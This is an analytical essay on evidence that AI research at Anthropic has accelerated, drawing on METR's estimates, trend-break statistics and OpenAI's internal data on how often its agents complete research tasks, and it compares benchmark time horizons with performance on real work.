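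METR drew on much more than these scores. Its list of sources, quoted by the AI blogger thezvi, includes data on training compute, staffing and spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. In return for this access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it admits that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

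### How to detect a change of slope

The simplest way to describe a speed-up is with a broken line, which has one slope up to a break at time t₀ and another slope afterwards:

- before the break: y = a + b·t
- after the break: y = a + b·t + c·(t − t₀)

The slope rose from b to b + c, so progress has sped up by a factor of (b + c)/b. The ECI rises roughly in a straight line, so its scores don't need a logarithmic scale.

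Suppose an index rises 15 points a year before the break and 28.5 points, or 1.9 times as much, afterwards.

| Months after the break | Gain at the old pace | Gain at the new pace | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 14.3 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 13.5 |

On the industry-wide index, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The gap after three months is half as wide as that interval, so a single score that is high by chance could look like a speed-up. After twelve months, the gap is twice as wide as the interval.

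The slope is even harder to measure than the level. If Epoch AI's range is a 95% interval, the typical error is about 1.7 points per model. The slope of a line through three models spread evenly over three months would then have a typical error of almost 10 points a year, which is most of the 13.5 points a year between the two paces. With six models spread over a year, the error falls to 2 points a year.

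Choosing the date of a speed-up after seeing the data makes the speed-up look more certain than it is, because noise makes some stretches of any series steeper than others. A test at one date fixed in advance can have a 5% chance of detecting a change that didn't happen. If an analyst tests ten dates and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5%.

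October 2025 may have been chosen by looking at the scores, since Rodriguez, in the podcast transcript *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, describes it as the point where the plotted scores suddenly get steeper. But she also notes that Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours at around that time, which is a reason for choosing the date that doesn't depend on the scores. METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with certain models left out, and almost every version gave about twice the old pace. These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one test or one model, but they all use the same year of scores, so they can't rule out a lucky year.

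The best way to check a break in the trend is to fix its date, then see how well the curve predicts the scores of new models. A curve that bends to follow noise will usually predict them badly. Epoch AI ran a similar test in April 2026 using models that already existed. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early models' scores, used them to predict scores over the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the test.

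On the ECI, on METR's time horizon and on an index of mathematics tests, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other upward-bending curves did almost as well on any single measure, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers hadn't trained their models for such conditions, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

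### One jump or a steeper line

In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was the only model far above Anthropic's old line, and Todd thought it was too early to call this a lasting speed-up. He thought it more plausible that the score was a fluke, or that Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals or had used an unusually large amount of computing power. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. Making a model that much larger produces a jump in ability, but a company can't keep repeating such an increase.

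Todd also named two results that would help settle the question. The first was Mythos's 80% time horizon, which he expected to be about six hours based on its score on Anthropic's index. METR measured 3.1 hours, about half that. The second was whether the next one or two big releases would also be above the ECI trend.

Later models stayed above the old trend on Anthropic's own index. The company's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

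The unreleased models' scores are the strongest public evidence against a single jump in ability. The blogger thezvi writes that one could argue from released models alone that ability jumped with Mythos and otherwise grew at the old rate. The unreleased models' scores make that argument much harder, but outsiders can't test those models.

Toby Ord still thinks a jump explains much of the rise. According to Rodriguez, he argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and that allowing for this reduces the speed-up to about 1.4. In the example above, a jump of 7.5 points followed by growth of 21 points a year (1.4 times 15) would give the same score after one year as steady growth of 28.5 points a year. After two years, the two paths would be 7.5 points apart, so scores from new models should show which reading is better.

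METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This counts against Ord's explanation if it is true of individual training runs as well as the company's total compute. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic didn't redact, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the finding more seriously, but outsiders can't use that evidence to choose between 1.4 and 1.9.

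### Anthropic's index and the industry-wide ECI

Across the industry, the last clear speed-up came in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before, and that METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. Epoch AI estimated the ECI's new pace at about 15 points a year using data to December 2025, and at 14 points a year using data to the start of September 2026. If the whole industry had doubled its pace in October 2025, the later estimate should have been clearly higher.

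Anthropic could have sped up while the industry-wide ECI trend stayed steady, if Anthropic started from behind. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi reports that the writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale and compared them with other companies' scores. Mythos was above Anthropic's own trend, but in this comparison it only moved Claude from well below OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them. Greenblatt of Redwood Research disputed that the comparison meant much. thezvi would compare Claude models only with each other, because Mythos probably shares the weaknesses that lowered earlier Claude models' scores.

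The conversion between the two indexes is also uncertain. Todd was told that Anthropic had tied its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high. This affects comparisons with other companies, but not the figure of 1.9, because stretching a scale changes the old and new slopes by the same factor.

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models. Anthropic may have been catching up, or its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. For example, a company that goes from 12 points a year to 22.8 has sped up by a factor of 1.9, but if the industry gains 15 points a year, the company is now only about 1.5 times as fast as the industry.

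If Anthropic was only catching up to its rivals, its progress should have slowed once it took the lead. But the unreleased models, which finished training after Mythos had taken a narrow lead, stayed on the steeper trend. This suggests that catching up isn't the whole explanation, although rivals may have unreleased models that improved just as fast. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested this explanation with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced that the result was right.

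### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9. AI's contribution would be 0.24 if the true speed-up were 1.3 times, and 1.6 if it were 3 times.

AI probably accounted for a smaller share of the speedup at first. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic interviewed the people involved in Mythos and attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

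Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. This argument is convincing for a single breakthrough but less so for inputs that keep growing. In May, Todd put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, enough to keep adding staff, data and experiments. METR concedes in its summary, translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI.

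Anthropic's staff report a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these answers very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do, partly because research also needs computing power for experiments.

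Todd estimated that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up AI progress by a factor of about 1.2. If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' productivity, the exponent is about 0.39. A fourfold productivity gain would then speed up progress by a factor of about 1.7, consistent with Anthropic's estimate of less than 2. METR also attributes a speedup of about 1.7 times (1 plus 0.72) to AI, which by the same formula implies that AI makes Anthropic's researchers roughly four times as productive.

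Anthropic's code output gives another, rougher estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who led the time-horizon paper, calculated from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' total output, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

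### Who had expected less

Greenblatt had considered a fourfold gain very unlikely. In April, he wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI assistance would have to be as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. He expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. After METR's report, he said he had been seriously wrong and took the report as strong evidence that superintelligence could come within one to two years.

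METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up either. Research usually gets harder as the easier improvements run out, and AI progress depends on growing computing power, so METR thought a large acceleration would probably need a notable increase in other inputs. thezvi changed his estimates only a little because he had already expected something like this result.

Anthropic had set a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By the time it reached that threshold, it planned to have stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its own AI development. In August, it reported a speed-up of less than 2. According to Rodriguez, METR later calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. If that figure is anywhere near as uncertain as METR's main estimate, it can't be distinguished from 2. Anthropic has since said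 in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

### One step or continuing acceleration

A broken line represents a pace that changed once and then stayed the same. But a pace that is still rising, which would fit forecasts with shrinking doubling times, could produce similar scores. Suppose an index gains 28.5 points in the year after the break. It may have risen at a steady pace, or its pace may have climbed evenly from 15 points a year to 42.

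| Time after the break | Total gain, steady pace | Total gain, rising pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14.3 | 10.9 |
| 12 months | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 24 months | 57 | 84 |

The two paths are only 3.4 points apart after six months and meet after twelve, so even a correct measurement of the average pace over the first year is little help in telling whether the pace is still rising. But over the following year, the index would gain 28.5 points on one path and 55.5 on the other.

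METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently. It found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

Rodriguez describes how the speed-up could compound, with two years of progress taking six months, then three months, then six weeks. For this to happen, each improvement in AI would have to speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. One doubling of the pace doesn't show that the pace will keep increasing. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still helps mainly as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

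Anthropic's index also focuses on tasks whose results are easy to check, and nobody knows whether less clearly defined work has sped up as much. The index can also understate progress. METR notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not been improving much faster than before, although AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. OpenAI's data on tasks from its own research are closer to the work that would have to speed up.

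## Success rates on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's agents do worse on the company's own research than you would expect from METR's chart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) gives the agents' success rates on tasks researchers assigned them in the course of their work. From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues from this data that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real work and how fast it is improving. His evidence is much stronger for the first claim than the second.

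### How OpenAI estimated the rates

OpenAI looked at whatever tasks its researchers gave to coding agents, so the tasks differ from month to month, whereas METR gives each new model the same set. OpenAI estimated how long the tasks would have taken a person and how often the agents completed them on their own, and both numbers depend on judgment.

OpenAI published a first version of the data in September. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, pointed out that the charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and that people had stepped in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the success rate a lot. If 30 of 100 tasks succeed, 35 fail and the other 35 are uncertain, the reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so the two sets of figures don't form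 a single series.

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
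| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

With differences this large, the overall success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers assigned only two kinds of task, monitoring and writing code to run models. If monitoring went from 0% to 39% of the tasks, the overall rate would rise from 25% to 46%, about the gain that OpenAI reports for two-to-four-hour tasks.

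A shift that extreme is unlikely, but the work did change. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from researchers' choice of tasks. But in September, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that researchers were giving agents more complex and longer-running tasks. If tasks also got harder within each range of lengths, the success rates would understate the agents' improvement.

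### Fast at a fixed length, slow at a fixed success rate

OpenAI's headline numbers track changes in the success rate on tasks of a fixed length. METR's formula, p = 1 / (1 + (d/h)^β), can convert between these rates and time horizons, which track changes in task length at a fixed success rate. Here p is the success rate, d is the task length, h is the length at which the success rate is 50%, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/d)^β, so success rates at two different lengths are enough to find h and β.

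The task lengths used here are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges. In March the odds were 0.30 on the shorter tasks and 0.15 on the longer ones. Doubling the length halved the odds, so β was 1. In October the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, so doubling the length cut them by only 37%, and β was 0.66.

| Measure | March | October | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | 2-fold | |
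| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | 2.7-fold | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

The agents' odds of success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. When the curve flattens, the task length at which agents succeed 50% of the time can rise a lot while the length at which they succeed 80% of the time barely changes. Someone who needs 80% reliability will therefore see very little progress, even though agents are improving rapidly on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

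Progress on long tasks was close to the benchmark trend. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, which implies 1.9 doublings in seven months. Shifting the whole March curve by that amount gives October success rates of 53% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 36% on longer ones. The actual rates were 46% and 35%. If the fitted curve is right, the shortfall was larger on tasks of a few minutes.

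The 80% horizons in the table are sensitive to small changes in the data, though, because they lie far outside the two ranges used to calculate them. If the October rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time less than 8 months. Naam uses OpenAI's fuller month-by-month data and also finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than one would predict by extending METR's chart. But at the benchmark's pace, the horizon would double only about once in four months, so a modest change in the tasks could hide most of the expected growth.

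### A gap of 33 times

Naam estimates OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, after raising it to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model, and he estimates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes from it. Google's chart covers a single period, so it doesn't show how fast the horizon is changing.

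He compares these figures with the horizons that the models' ECI scores imply, which are 8.8 hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and 6.2 hours for Google (41 times as long). METR hasn't measured 80% horizons that long, but they are plausible extensions of its chart. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May, and doubling that every four months gives 7.4 hours by October. An agent with an 8.8-hour horizon should succeed on more than 80% of two-to-four-hour tasks, but OpenAI's succeeded on 46%. Errors in the conversion from ECI points can't explain a gap this large.

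Some of the gap probably comes from the unit, since Naam accepts that an expert in the field might finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's testers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, a task that METR would count as ten hours could count as one hour at OpenAI. That would account for 3.3 of the five doublings in the gap, or about two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 3.3 would remain unexplained, so Naam is right that the difference between testers and experts doesn't explain everything.

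Hopeless tasks can also have a surprisingly large effect at 80%. Let c be the share of tasks that any agent could complete, because the instructions make sense and the tools work. The success rate becomes

p = c / (1 + (d/h)^β)

With β = 1, the 80% horizon is h · (c/0.8 − 1). If agents can do every task (c = 1), that is a quarter of h. If 10% of tasks are impossible for them (c = 0.9), it is an eighth of h, so the 80% horizon halves while the 50% horizon falls by a fifth. If 20% are impossible (c = 0.8), no task is short enough for agents to succeed 80% of the time.

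A constant share of hopeless tasks cuts every month's horizon by the same factor, so it lowers the level without changing the slope. A rising share flattens the slope. A rise from 5% to 12.5% in four months, perhaps because researchers had begun to try agents on more doubtful work, would cancel a full doubling of ability. Naam's allowance for such tasks makes his estimate of the level more accurate, but making the same allowance every month would not correct the growth rate for a rising share.

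### From a gap to a delay

If real work and the benchmark improve at the same pace, the gap between them is an error in the level, and it delays every forecast date by the same amount. OpenAI's factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Google's factor of 41 is about 21 months. Real research at OpenAI in October 2026 would then be where the benchmark was in early 2025, and it would reach today's benchmark level in mid-2028.

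If the time horizon for real work grows more slowly than the benchmark horizon, the delay depends on how far ahead the target is. The table uses starting horizons of 16 minutes for real work and 8.8 hours for the benchmark, and an assumed doubling time of four months for the benchmark. A working month is 167 hours, as before.

| Doubling time in real work | Years until 8.8 hours | Years until a working month | Years behind the benchmark at a working month |
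|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 7 months | 2.9 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| 12 months | 5.0 | 9.3 | 7.9 |
| 19 months | 8.0 | 14.7 | 13.3 |

The choice of slope affects the dates far more than whether the gap is 33 or 10. At four months per doubling, a gap of 10 instead of 33 brings every date forward by about seven months. Moving from the slope in the first row to the one in the last changes the wait for month-long tasks by more than eleven years.

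METR's original study gives some reason to expect parallel growth, since AI systems improved on its messier tasks at about the same rate as on the others. But Todd points out that none of those tasks was as messy as novel research, which is the work Naam is concerned with.

Naam also finds that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated task lengths in real work by more than a factor of 100. He acknowledges that AI 2027 had said a large gap between benchmark and real tasks was possible. At a constant doubling time of four months, a gap of a factor of 100 takes only 27 months to close, so he needs the evidence on slope to argue that superintelligence is much further away.

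### Witkin's and Marcus's objections

Witkin questioned the realism of METR's tasks before this data appeared, drawing on METR's own list of how they differ from real work. The tasks are scored automatically, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgments. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require the worker to economise on a limited resource, and very few penalise mistakes heavily. Lee adds that in real workplaces the goal can change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good.

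OpenAI's figures support Witkin's point about the level of AI capability, but not his stronger claim that we learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI could replace large numbers of knowledge workers. The benchmark trend predicted a large improvement on long tasks during 2026, and OpenAI saw about that much on its own work, even if some of it came from the choice of tasks. Witkin also objects that METR took its human times from a small, biased sample of its peers, but a uniform bias in those times would again affect only the level.

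This data seems to strengthen Marcus's complaint that 50% is a low bar. Even on monitoring, where agents did best in the table above, they failed one time in five. Marcus also thinks it's unfair to test only jobs that take a day or two, since software engineers may oversee projects that last months or years. He suspects that much of the recent progress comes from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks. If so, agents should do best on tasks whose results a computer can verify.

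Agents with a low 80% horizon can still be useful. If an agent has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task and its work takes 20 minutes to check, handing it the task saves about an hour on average. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024.

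These are hypothetical choices by the seller's employees, and they don't measure research output. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes assignments that looked finished but had errors that took people substantial work to correct. Still, the staff value the agents far more than a 16-minute horizon would suggest.

### METR's tests of longer tasks and of judgment

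METR tried to make its tests more like real research by using longer and more open-ended tasks in its 20 November update. Growth continued on the time-horizon tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

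If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is 18 times the 133 minutes calculated above from OpenAI's October rates. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a delay of 15 months. The gap therefore seems somewhat smaller at 50% success than at 80%, though the two figures may not refer to the same model.

Models did less well on the judgment tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's grades for test design improved over the year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Faisal is harsher, reporting that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Two grades a year apart show the direction of change but aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's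 Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Another of METR's experiments used the NanoGPT speedrun, a real research project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and success is easy to check. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared the cost of improvements by people and by AI agents. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% reduction in training time, an estimate METR calls very uncertain. The agents could spend up to $10,000 per run.

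GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1% and 1.5%. METR calculated that people and the best agent would achieve the same improvement with a budget of about $3,300 each. That would pay for 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour.

That amount isn't a time horizon, but it suggests that agents can sometimes compete with people on real research worth much more than 16 minutes of labour. The project had a precise goal and was scored by time. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents fell short when researchers gave them the main questions of two unpublished AI papers without such a clear measure of success. So the gap seems to depend at least as much on whether anyone can easily check the result as on whether the task is real.

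### Separating the level from the slope

OpenAI could remove much of the uncertainty about its growth rate by testing its March and October models on samples of tasks from both months. If the October model had the same advantage on both samples, the change in what researchers delegate would explain little of the trend. OpenAI would also have to publish success rates for short tasks, with the reasons for failure, so that others could tell whether the share of hopeless tasks had changed.

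Researchers who know the code could check the unit separately by timing themselves on a sample of OpenAI's tasks and a sample of METR's. If they needed a tenth of METR's published times at every task length, the two measures would differ only by a constant factor, and the growth rate would be the same in both. If they needed half the time on short tasks and a twentieth on long ones, METR's chart would make growth look steeper than it is in expert hours.

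New data on the same mix of tasks should also help distinguish between the two readings fairly soon. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon in real work would change as follows.

| Date | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 19 months |
|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 45 minutes | 20 minutes |
| October 2027 | 128 minutes | 25 minutes |

In April the two forecasts would differ by a factor of 2.3, and a change in the tasks could still produce a gap of that size. By October 2027 they would differ by a factor of five. A second chart from Google, made the same way as its first, would give a slope from a company with different researchers and tasks.
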